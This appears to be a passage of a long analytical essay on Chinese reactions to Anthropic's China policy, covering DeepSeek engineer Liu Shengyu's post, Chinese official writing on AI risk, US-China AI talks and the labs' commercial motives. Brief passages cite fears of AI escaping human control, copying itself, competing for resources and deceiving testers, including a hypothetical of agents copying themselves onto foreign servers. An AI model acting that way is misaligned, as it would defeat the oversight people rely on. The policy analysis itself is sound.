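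Tech Buzz China's profile gives only the first reason, which makes his departure look more like a protest than his own account does. He also moved to another American lab, so he was objecting to Anthropic's language rather than to American AI. He was probably not softening his views out of tact, since he has said that with no mentor or old friends in the industry, he can "call out whoever I want".

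### Distrusting the company, admiring the product

Relations worsened in February 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using tens of thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude. Chinese commentators saw this as a bad-faith political attack, and many called it "the thief crying thief", as ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports. They meant that Anthropic had trained its own models on web data gathered without permission. Someone could accuse Anthropic of this hypocrisy and still believe that the fake accounts were real.

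Chinese writers nevertheless still measured their own companies against Claude. In July the technology publication Zimubang profiled the AI company Zhipu under a headline calling it the Chinese company most like Anthropic (凤凰网's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026)). Two months later Zimubang attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown in a column on the technology site DoNews (DoNews' *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*), but the writer still credited Claude's early success in programming, mathematics and agents with setting the direction for every other large model.

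### Liu Shengyu's farewell to his craft

That column was about Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose attack on Anthropic became the best-known expression of this distrust. He made it in a WeChat post published just after midnight on September 14, 2026, under a title that means roughly "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Most of the post, which the financial site Wallstreetcn reprinted (龙, in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*), has nothing to do with Anthropic.

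Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he had just written the most important one for DeepSeek V4.1. He wrote that in one year AI had gone from looking things up for him to optimizing kernels by itself, and he expected it to match or overtake him within six to twelve months. He thought he would still have work, as a "mecha pilot" steering AI agents, but would lose the quiet afternoons of coding that he loved. He compared himself to a master knitter after the invention of the knitting machine.

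He kept making the models faster anyway, because he enjoyed it and because other companies' models would replace him even if he stopped. Amodei bases his case for a lead over China on a similar idea, that it is hard to slow down with a rival close behind.

Liu ended with a political argument that AI might push society towards one of two extremes. In one, which he called communism, productivity rises enormously and people live much better. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources, and a tiny minority uses the best AI while everyone else has weak AI. People at the bottom would struggle to rise, because they would need the strongest AI to do so and could not get it.

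He concluded that the most advanced AI should be open, cheap and available to everyone. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to offer it that way, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was exaggerating. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because releasing powerful models openly might make the second future a little less likely.

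Liu did not mention chip controls, the ownership rule or the essay Amodei had published two days earlier. His argument did not depend on Anthropic being American, since a Chinese company that kept the world's best model to itself would create the same division. He also gave no reason for fearing Anthropic more than OpenAI.

Liu's remedy of open weights and low prices is also incomplete, because neither removes the advantage of owning the most chips. A student who downloads DeepSeek's weights and rents one chip is still far behind a company that can run a million copies of the same model. Low prices would help that student more than open weights would.

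### Readers and editors

The post drew more than 100,000 reads on WeChat and topped Zhihu's trending list, according to *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026). Zhang found sympathetic coverage in Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai. Commenters on Zhihu, on Xiaohongshu and under the post itself praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Some dismissed Amodei's warnings as worn-out alarmism, but people at DeepSeek have been less dismissive. Liu wrote that humans have never hesitated to destroy themselves, and his colleague Chen Deli said in 2025 that he worried about what AI could do to society, according to Gizmodo's *I view the impact it could have on society negatively*.

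News outlets disagreed about the post's main point. The first reports, such as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026), led with an engineer whose own work was making him obsolete. A day later, the news site Guancha asked in a headline whether Liu was hitting back at Anthropic (网易's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026)). It quoted a commenter who was pleased that the counterattack had come from an engineer rather than the PR department. Zimubang wrote in a column that Liu was fiercely rebutting the "slowdown consensus" of Amodei and Altman, though he never raised that subject. The Spanish news agency EFE led with his warning about AI concentrated in American companies (ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026)).

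Liu objected to some of this on the evening of September 15. He wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, not to express fear of unemployment, still less to dwell on DeepSeek's openness or how unlikable Anthropic is. He added that the views were his own, not his employer's, but he did not take them back. Zimubang's column, published the next day, called the post a rebuttal and quoted this clarification in its last paragraph.

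Wallstreetcn's reprint lacks the aside about censors that Zhang translated, so Liu or an editor may have cut it.

The size of the audience is weak evidence of how many people agreed with Liu about Anthropic, since many readers may have come for the passages about losing a craft to AI. Commenters are self-selected and risk little by attacking Anthropic. The reception does show that a DeepSeek engineer could publish this opinion, receive strong praise for it and keep the post online. Finding out how common the opinion is among Chinese researchers would require questioning a sample of them in private, including those who never comment.

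### Conviction and balance sheets

Zhang distinguishes political analysts from technologists in explaining the anger. She writes that analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but look to "balance sheets and polls" for the real motive and expect to find a coordinated plot against China. She traces this habit to the Maoist decades. It leads the analysts to miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they fight among themselves.

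She gives an example from a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, where she explained Amodei's case for keeping democracies ahead to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. He was baffled that the argument was so simple and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

In her account, technologists grew up in an international field and until recently believed that they and the Americans shared utopian hopes and a practical attitude to business. They are furious to have discovered that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Many are angry because they have decided that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, which the analysts doubt.

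Some Chinese critics link the US labs' warnings about AI to the labs' financial interests. A Fudan University study cited Anthropic's plans to sell shares to explain its June call for a pause, and a Zimubang columnist discussed the call to slow down alongside reports that the company might go public in October at more than $2 trillion. Technologists consider finances too, and the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan tied talk of danger to company valuations.

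A company can also sincerely hold a belief and use it strategically. In ChinAI, Ding describes Anthropic's view of China as dogma and also accuses the company of using a sense of emergency strategically. Zhang grants that the analysts' methods "aren't wrong", and that nobody builds a trillion-dollar business on ideology alone. An analyst may learn from Anthropic's finances why it promotes a belief so loudly without learning whether its leaders hold it.

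The second half of Zhang's explanation is harder to test. The tone did harden from "small-minded" in January 2025 to "techno-fascist" in September 2026, but the first remark comes from professional chat groups and the second from public comment threads, where strangers are ruder. Liu's clarification that Anthropic was not his main subject also fits poorly with an account of radicalization. Yao, who had worked with the Americans in question, did not conclude that hostility to China was their only motive. He thought most of his colleagues disliked the phrase that helped drive him out.

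Anyone who dismisses Amodei's fears because they suit Anthropic has the same reason to be suspicious of DeepSeek for giving away its model weights. The Zimubang column says that Liu's ideals coincide perfectly with his employer's business model. In July Huxiu published what it described as a transcript of a talk to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and warned that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed it. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and those prices are already too low for outsiders to make money running its models. If so, DeepSeek loses few customers by giving away the weights.

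### Who should hold powerful AI

Liu's objection would still apply even if Anthropic cared nothing for money. If the company sold Claude at cost but still decided who could use its best model, nobody could accuse it of protecting its profits, but a few people would still control something that everyone else needed. Liu might even think sincerity made matters worse, because a company that believes it has a duty to stay ahead will not give up its lead for any amount of money. Competition among five closed labs would largely answer the commercial complaint, but it would not satisfy Liu, who wants everyone to have the best models.

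Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic warned that China could use AI for mass surveillance if it drew level with the United States, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *딥시크 V4.1 개발자 류성위, 앤트로픽 AGI 독점을 히틀러 원자탄 선점에 비유*, noted that Liu describes Anthropic as something the world needs protection from, much as Amodei describes China as something democracies must hold in check.

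The labs' answer to Liu is that "everyone" includes people who want to do harm. When someone misuses Claude over the internet, Anthropic can refuse the request or close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. According to 송, Anthropic said it had caught a Chinese state-backed group using Claude Code for a large, mostly automated spying campaign. Anthropic could see and stop the attackers, although keeping its model closed had not kept them out. DeepSeek could not detect or stop attackers who ran its models on their own machines.

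However, Anthropic has to monitor its customers to catch such attacks. Guancha reports that it keeps prompts and answers from its newest models for 30 days, and for up to two years if they trigger a safety alert, because some attacks can only be detected across hundreds of harmless-looking requests. Nvidia and Palantir restricted their use of Claude over this. The arms maker Northrop Grumman runs open models on computers with no outside connection. The labs' safety argument therefore relies on the same power that Liu distrusts, since a company that can detect and block spies can also read any other customer's prompts and cut off their access.

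Liu's comparison with the atomic bomb weakens his case. If advanced AI is that dangerous, making it open and cheap would give it to everyone, including the next Hitler. The engineer who answered Amodei in January 2025 avoided this problem by denying that AI is like nuclear weapons. Liu could reply that he meant the power a sole holder has over everyone else, which shrinks when many people have the technology.

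That reply works for some abilities but not others. No company can use a good programming assistant to dominate the rest if they all have one. But if every criminal has a model that turns software flaws into working attacks, the fact that defenders have one too is only partly reassuring. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, can already do some of that work.

DeepSeek's engineers also have reasons for openness other than restraining a monopoly. Gao Xi, a research engineer there, said the company had released its software for running models so that artificial general intelligence would arrive sooner, and that "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time" (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*). Liu wondered whether AI would be able to improve itself within one to three years. If it can, the argument for giving everyone the best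 models will have to hold for systems far more capable than the one he had just helped release.

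## Chinese writers who accept the danger but reject the restrictions

The Chinese government's position is roughly that Anthropic's motives are suspect but AI might still escape human control. It was planning for that danger two years before Amodei's September 2026 essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the planning to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters would not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence.

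In May 2026 the regulator helped issue guidelines for AI agents. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Get better" is a soft requirement, but rules that require work from Chinese companies are stronger evidence than speeches that officials are worried. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI labs. China has not proposed this for its own labs, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

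In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping expressed concern about AI and criticized restrictions. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation used by *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others. Xinhua's commentary on the speech said that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling its development. Later official writers repeat both points, sometimes word for word, so they are mostly restating a single position.

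### The warning in Qiushi

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. The writer thought frontier models already showed signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The writer also thought no country could contain such risks alone.

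Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already mentioned loss-of-control risks to human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on November 27 in a shorter article, so its publication was not a mistake.

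The writer wanted countries to share tools for tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, set safety red lines while leaving industry room to experiment, and help poorer countries build their own AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down. To argue for common rules, the writer cited a case from 2026, when flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries and conflicting national rules on disclosing such flaws delayed the response. Countries should work through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai that year, the writer argued, and begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

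That order is inconsistent with the warning. If models are already slipping out of human control, joint flood forecasts will do nothing about it for years. The writer defended the order as realistic, arguing that rival blocs can agree on little in the short term.

In the essay, the writer accused "certain countries", clearly meaning the United States, of turning AI into a security issue and a tool, imposing round after round of unilateral export controls, and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. The writer argued that this had damaged trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. This safety argument against the controls is more definite than the one in the "Cold War playbook" commentary. The shorter article of November 27 omits it but keeps the warning about human survival.

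### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and the secret police. His article on AI came out in the internet regulator's magazine on September 13, 2026, one day after Amodei's essay and so almost certainly too soon to be a reply to it. The financial site 金融界 summarized the six risks he listed:

1. Hostile forces use AI to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk.
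2. AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code faster than before.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather data, and careless users leak it.
4. Countries with a technological lead use it to hold others back.
5. AI strains the law and public order.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

None of the six is about an AI escaping its makers. Chen mostly fears what people will do with AI, starting with how they might use it against the Party's rule. He and the writer in Qiushi therefore acknowledge different dangers.

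Under the second risk, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a new phase. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. But Chen took the models' power seriously, while Liu Shaoshan was telling the Global Times that AI companies gain from making their products sound dangerous. If Chen was right about the models, the companies' warnings were at least partly accurate, even if the companies gained from making them.

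The fourth risk on Chen's list is US restrictions, although he also avoided naming the country. He described governments that use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to limit others in the name of "national security". He therefore lists the controls as a separate threat to China's security, alongside cyberattacks and spying.

However, Chen relied on national security himself. Under the third risk, he warned that Chinese users send sensitive information abroad when they process it with foreign AI products. OpenAI had made almost the same argument about DeepSeek in March 2025. Chen was warning people in his own country, while OpenAI wanted other countries to act, but anyone who accepts his concern about data must also accept much of OpenAI's.

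Chen's remedies were mostly domestic. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster work on AI laws. He also asked for more research on chips and software. He counts Chinese computing technology as part of AI security, so the chip controls obstruct one of his safety measures as well as Chinese industry.

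Chen did not want China to slow down either. He called AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and treated innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Amodei also thinks his own side has to stay ahead to be safe. The two men disagree about whose lead would be safe, and that disagreement gives neither government a reason to concede.

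### Scholars who wanted safety work without the controls

In *Governing AI before it governs us* (January 2026), Jia and Wang had proposed a more specific starting point than Qiushi did. They wanted to begin with technical safety standards, which they called "the lowest common denominator among states". They also wanted AI systems to help identify risks and issue warnings while humans kept responsibility for decisions. Standards are a better first step than flood forecasts, because agreeing on how to test an agent for deception already addresses part of the danger.

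A writer in China Daily accepts national control over critical infrastructure, sensitive data and security applications, but sees little justification for splitting safety research or the governance of the riskiest frontier models along national lines. That position would be compatible with OpenAI's proposal to keep some Chinese models out of sensitive data centers. It would not obviously permit a ban on chip sales to all Chinese companies, since most have nothing to do with infrastructure or defense.

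Both proposals deal with cooperation in general. Chinese experts who commented on Amodei's plan itself said less about its safety measures. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that major economies needed to coordinate. He attributed the American position to zero-sum thinking, saying, "If someone else gets ahead, they think that country will push them down." Neither he nor the two other experts in the article discussed Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside American labs, which a Chinese critic could have welcomed without China giving anything up.

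None of the three defended Amodei or thought the criticism of him unfair. The closest thing to a defense came in early 2025, when many engineers in the WeChat groups granted that he was not entirely wrong. The Global Times was unlikely to quote a defender, so its choice of experts is weak evidence of how many Chinese scholars would accept parts of his plan. Liu Shaoshan, for one, wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously even though he thought the companies profited from talking about them.

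### Xiang's charge of contradiction

People's Daily Online reported that the telecom commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's plan contradictory because Amodei sought China's cooperation while also aiming to widen the American lead. Amodei did hold both positions. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Amodei's answer is that democracies must secure a lead first. In an October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips, and then share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Under his proposal, the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. The September 2026 plan similarly puts coordination among democracies before coordination with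 authoritarian governments.

This is logically consistent. In the 1970s the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting exports of advanced technology to it. It is unclear whether the approach would work on China, because an agreement has to be worth more to Beijing than a refusal, and a larger American lead gives it reasons both to agree and to refuse.

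If the US and China agreed to freeze their best models at the current level, China would give up a fair chance of catching up if it were only six months behind. If chip controls have stretched the gap to two years, that chance is smaller, so China would lose less by giving up the race, but it would also be freezing itself two years behind. Beijing would sign only if it feared an AI disaster more than staying behind, or if Washington offered something in return.

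The obvious thing for the US to offer China is chips, since chip controls give it bargaining power when China can get them lifted by agreeing to something. In November, Amodei still wanted to keep the controls while coordinating with China, which seems to rule out that offer, at least at first. Xiang has a point on those terms, because China would be agreeing to slow down and would still be short of chips.

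Amodei's best reply is that only the side that is ahead can risk stopping first. If neither country were ahead, each would fear that the other would use a pause to overtake it. With a nine-month lead, American labs could halt for six months before China had promised anything. That would be much better evidence of good faith than a speech. But Amodei can't commit anyone else to such a halt, and on September 15, three days after his essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China.

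A lead also gives little bargaining power if the other side doesn't believe it exists. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. They also expected more curbs, which they thought would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right about self-sufficiency, the chips Washington could offer will be worth less to China each year, and Washington will have less to bargain with if it builds its lead first and negotiates later.

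The writer in Qiushi would reverse the order, building trust first and taking up hard subjects later. Like the other plan, this would delay an agreement that both authors say is urgent. Its own weakness is that Washington could not tell from a record of joint disaster relief whether a Chinese lab was obeying a limit on training.

### What Beijing and Washington agreed

Lizzi Lee, who asked what safety cooperation would look like under the chip controls, described the problem more neutrally than Xiang. She is an economist turned journalist who works in the United States, so she was explaining Beijing's view from outside. In the report carried by ABC News, she said both countries want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

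The two governments partly answered her question within two weeks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on a communication channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Xi and Trump met at the White House on September 24 and agreed to set up the channel, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that would next meet in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight outcomes.

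The agreement lacked detail. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if a Chinese lab found agents copying themselves onto foreign servers, it was unclear whether Beijing would have to report this before the agents did any damage. The governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list used "AI".

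CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI for competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted technology competition among the unresolved questions.

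Xinhua's list does not mention chips or export controls, so Beijing apparently accepted the channel without getting the controls lifted. It did so about two weeks after the US advisory on distillation. The same thing happened in November. The Commerce Department restricted overseas chip rentals on November 16, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said the two sides also wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs noted that China's own record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail.

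In an earlier case, in late 2024, Xi and President Biden issued a joint statement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, two years after the first major chip controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites the statement as a sign that limited progress is possible. It suggests biological weapons as a next subject, since neither country wants AI to help terrorists make them. Unofficial talks also continued between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which had held 14 rounds on AI and security since 2019, according to CISS (2026).

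Restrictions and cooperation can therefore coexist, at least where cooperation requires little sacrifice. Lee's question is harder to answer for measures that would require each side to give something up.

| Form of cooperation | Would the chip controls get in the way? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | No | Agreed in September 2026, terms undefined |
| Official talks on AI risks | No | Agreed in September 2026 |
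| Human control of nuclear weapons | No | Joint statement in 2024 |
| Keeping AI from helping to make biological weapons | Hardly | Suggested in ChinaFile |
| Common technical safety standards | Only if officials treat shared tests as leaks | Proposed by Jia and Wang |
| A verified pause in training | Probably, unless lifting them is part of the deal | Supported by Amodei on conditions, no agreement |

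Amodei's argument depends most on the pause, which the controls make easier to verify in one way and harder in others. Inspectors would have to know roughly how many advanced chips each country has. Fewer chips are easier to monitor, but smuggled chips are hidden from the start and lack the sales records that legal purchases leave. A country that has spent years getting around controls also has more to hide from inspectors, including how it got the chips.

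## How far commercial interest explains the labs' requests

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests cannot show whether the companies were motivated by profit, because the same measures would have helped their sales and, by their own account, made everyone safer. Chip controls hold back both a commercial competitor and a geopolitical rival, so a company would ask for them whether it wanted profit or feared the rival.

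The informative cases are those in which commercial interest and conviction would lead a company to act differently. A company that cared only about revenue would not give up sales without getting something in return. It would start warning about China when Chinese products began to compete with its own, and it would welcome any ban on a cheaper rival. A company acting purely on conviction would have made its requests before it had Chinese competitors, and it would oppose restrictions that helped its sales without making anyone safer. A company with both motives would push hardest for policies that served both. When the motives conflicted, it would sometimes accept a loss, though probably not a ruinous one.

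### What the ownership rule cost

Anthropic gave up money most clearly in September 2025, when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

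The executive had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, and neither report gives the period the figure covers. Anthropic might have lost some of the money anyway if the lawyer Nicholas Cook was right that Chinese groups were already choosing domestic AI. It could also afford the loss, since it had announced a $13 billion funding round that same week.

A company can also give up revenue now to earn more later. By August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. If the rule had slowed Chinese competitors enough to protect half a percent of that, or $325 million, it would have paid for itself. But this would have been a strange bet in 2025, because distillers could easily evade the rule. The rule is good evidence that Anthropic cared about something besides sales, but since the company could afford the loss, it doesn't show how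 much more Anthropic would have given up.

Anthropic may have hoped to please Washington and win government contracts, as the early 2025 essay on Amodei's hostility suggested. That motive would not easily explain its later dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which got it blacklisted in February 2026, according to Axios.

### What Amodei wanted before DeepSeek

The earlier call for controls that Amodei mentioned in his January 2025 essay was a Wall Street Journal article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) asked the incoming administration to track exported AI hardware and to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import American chips.

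| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei asks the Senate to secure the supply of chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2024 | Amodei proposes that democracies gain a lead, partly by blocking adversaries' access to chips |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| January 6, 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger's article |
| About January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 29, 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* |

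The article came out before DeepSeek's R1 but after its V3. Amodei later wrote that V3 should have made people take notice, and that "we certainly did", so he could still have been reacting to DeepSeek.

Amodei's two earlier statements are better evidence. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he recommended securing chips, chipmaking equipment and trained models, seventeen months before DeepSeek released V3. He referred only to "adversaries" and "bad actors", without naming China, but the US had introduced its chip controls on China in October 2022. In October 2024, he called his plan an "entente strategy", in a passage quoted by Transformer.

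Amodei's testimony also contains an early version of his September 2026 argument. He told the senators that securing the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. He wanted new models, including Anthropic's, to pass safety tests before release, and he thought a substantial slowdown might be necessary. Chinese critics who thought he had added the safety argument late were therefore wrong about the timing.

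In the January 2025 article, written for a new Trump administration, Amodei and Pottinger promised a "historic advantage" and said that AI could extend American military pre-eminence. They did not mention slowing down. Amodei was making the same request as before but giving different reasons for it. This does not make him insincere, since people often have several reasons for wanting something and choose the one their listener will like. But a reader in Beijing who knew only the 2025 version had little reason to think the controls were about safety.

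The dates rule out the popular story that DeepSeek frightened Amodei into supporting chip controls, but they do not rule out commercial interest. When advanced chips are scarce, each one that Nvidia cannot sell in China is one more for American labs to buy. That benefit existed before any Chinese model competed with Claude.

### OpenAI as a national champion

OpenAI's March 2025 submission contains no comparable sacrifice. It proposed denying American AI to China, but ChatGPT was already unavailable there. Lehane tended to favor sales where they might conflict with security. He wanted Washington to abolish caps on the computing power friendly countries could buy, even though more chips abroad mean more chances for smuggling. He also thought any controls on model weights should still help American models spread in place of Chinese ones.

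The Internet Governance Project, the Georgia Tech group that called OpenAI's submission "neo-mercantilist", saw it as the third round of a campaign that had earlier targeted Huawei and TikTok. The group pointed out that the submission opens by quoting a presidential order about America's "global dominance", and that OpenAI promised people freedom from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" while asking for new restrictions to keep them away from foreign AI.

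The mercantilist label describes OpenAI's requests largely accurately, although the group overstated the proposed ban. It is less helpful for explaining OpenAI's motive, because a mercantilist wants a strong state as well as a rich company. OpenAI could fit the description and still sincerely fear China.

The group also warned that if every digital link with China was treated as a security threat, governments would end up restricting everything from Wi-Fi routers to cars. It said companies that turned AI into a geopolitical race would invite rules that hurt their own markets. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models off the market.

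### Distillation and the share sales

Limits on distillation serve both sales and security. In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained a model on OpenAI's outputs, which would have breached OpenAI's terms of service, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei later explained in a post published by Anthropic that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. That worries people who want America to stay ahead, and it also threatens sales of Claude, because some customers will wait a few months for a similar, much cheaper model. Either motive would lead a lab to request these limits, so the request is not evidence for one over the other.

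The planned stock market listings are also weak evidence of motive, because they can explain almost anything the labs say. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). A cynic could say he was reassuring investors, and could also say that his warnings about China were meant to make Anthropic look indispensable. The listings did give Anthropic and OpenAI a real stake in how dangerous and how far ahead they seemed. But since that stake could explain both Amodei's confidence and his alarm, neither confirms that it motivated him.

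### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 letter

The best test came in July 2026, when Washington seemed ready to give the closed-model companies the protection that critics said they wanted.

On July 17 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within hours K3 led a ranking of models by how well they code the visible parts of websites and apps, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). Gary Marcus wrote that K3 called OpenAI's and Anthropic's business models into question and could badly damage their prospects on the stock market. Moonshot published the model's weights on July 27, as it had promised, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

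Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported on July 20 that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several milder measures the year before:

- putting Chinese labs on the entity list, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a license;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
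- making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had proposed banning open-source models. The source said that colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped all of these proposals, but that some of them had since left.

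The source's account of private lobbying is the most direct evidence for the commercial reading, since such lobbying would contradict what the labs said in public. But the source named no lab, and "or their allies" could refer to many people. OpenAI's 2025 submission documents a request of roughly this kind, though only for data centers. No similar document from Anthropic has come to light.

On July 24 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and groups had signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described those three as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by August 3 the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories.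 The signatories admitted that nobody can recall weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers.

Anthropic still didn't sign. Amodei answered late on July 27 with the post in which he denied ever seeking a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about his two main fears. The first was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret and only for its army, which it could do whether or not American companies used its public models. The second was that someone would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and such people "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never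 been my goal". He asked instead for chip controls, a crackdown on distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

A company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to write this. It could have supported the ban or stayed quiet while others fought for it. Signing the letter would also have been easier than refusing, as OpenAI and Google found. Amodei said he refused because he doubted that access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers, a reason unrelated to China. Someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, he argued, while a defense against it took years.

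Amodei gave up little by issuing this denial, however. He published it under pressure, after much of the industry had already come out against a ban. He can also oppose a general ban on open models and still support measures that remove the strongest Chinese ones from the American market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the entity list over distillation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). If Bessent had put Moonshot on that list, an American start-up using Kimi could have lost access to later versions, much as it would under a ban. Amodei asked for "policy interventions" against distillation without saying whether he would accept such a listing.

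### How China reacted

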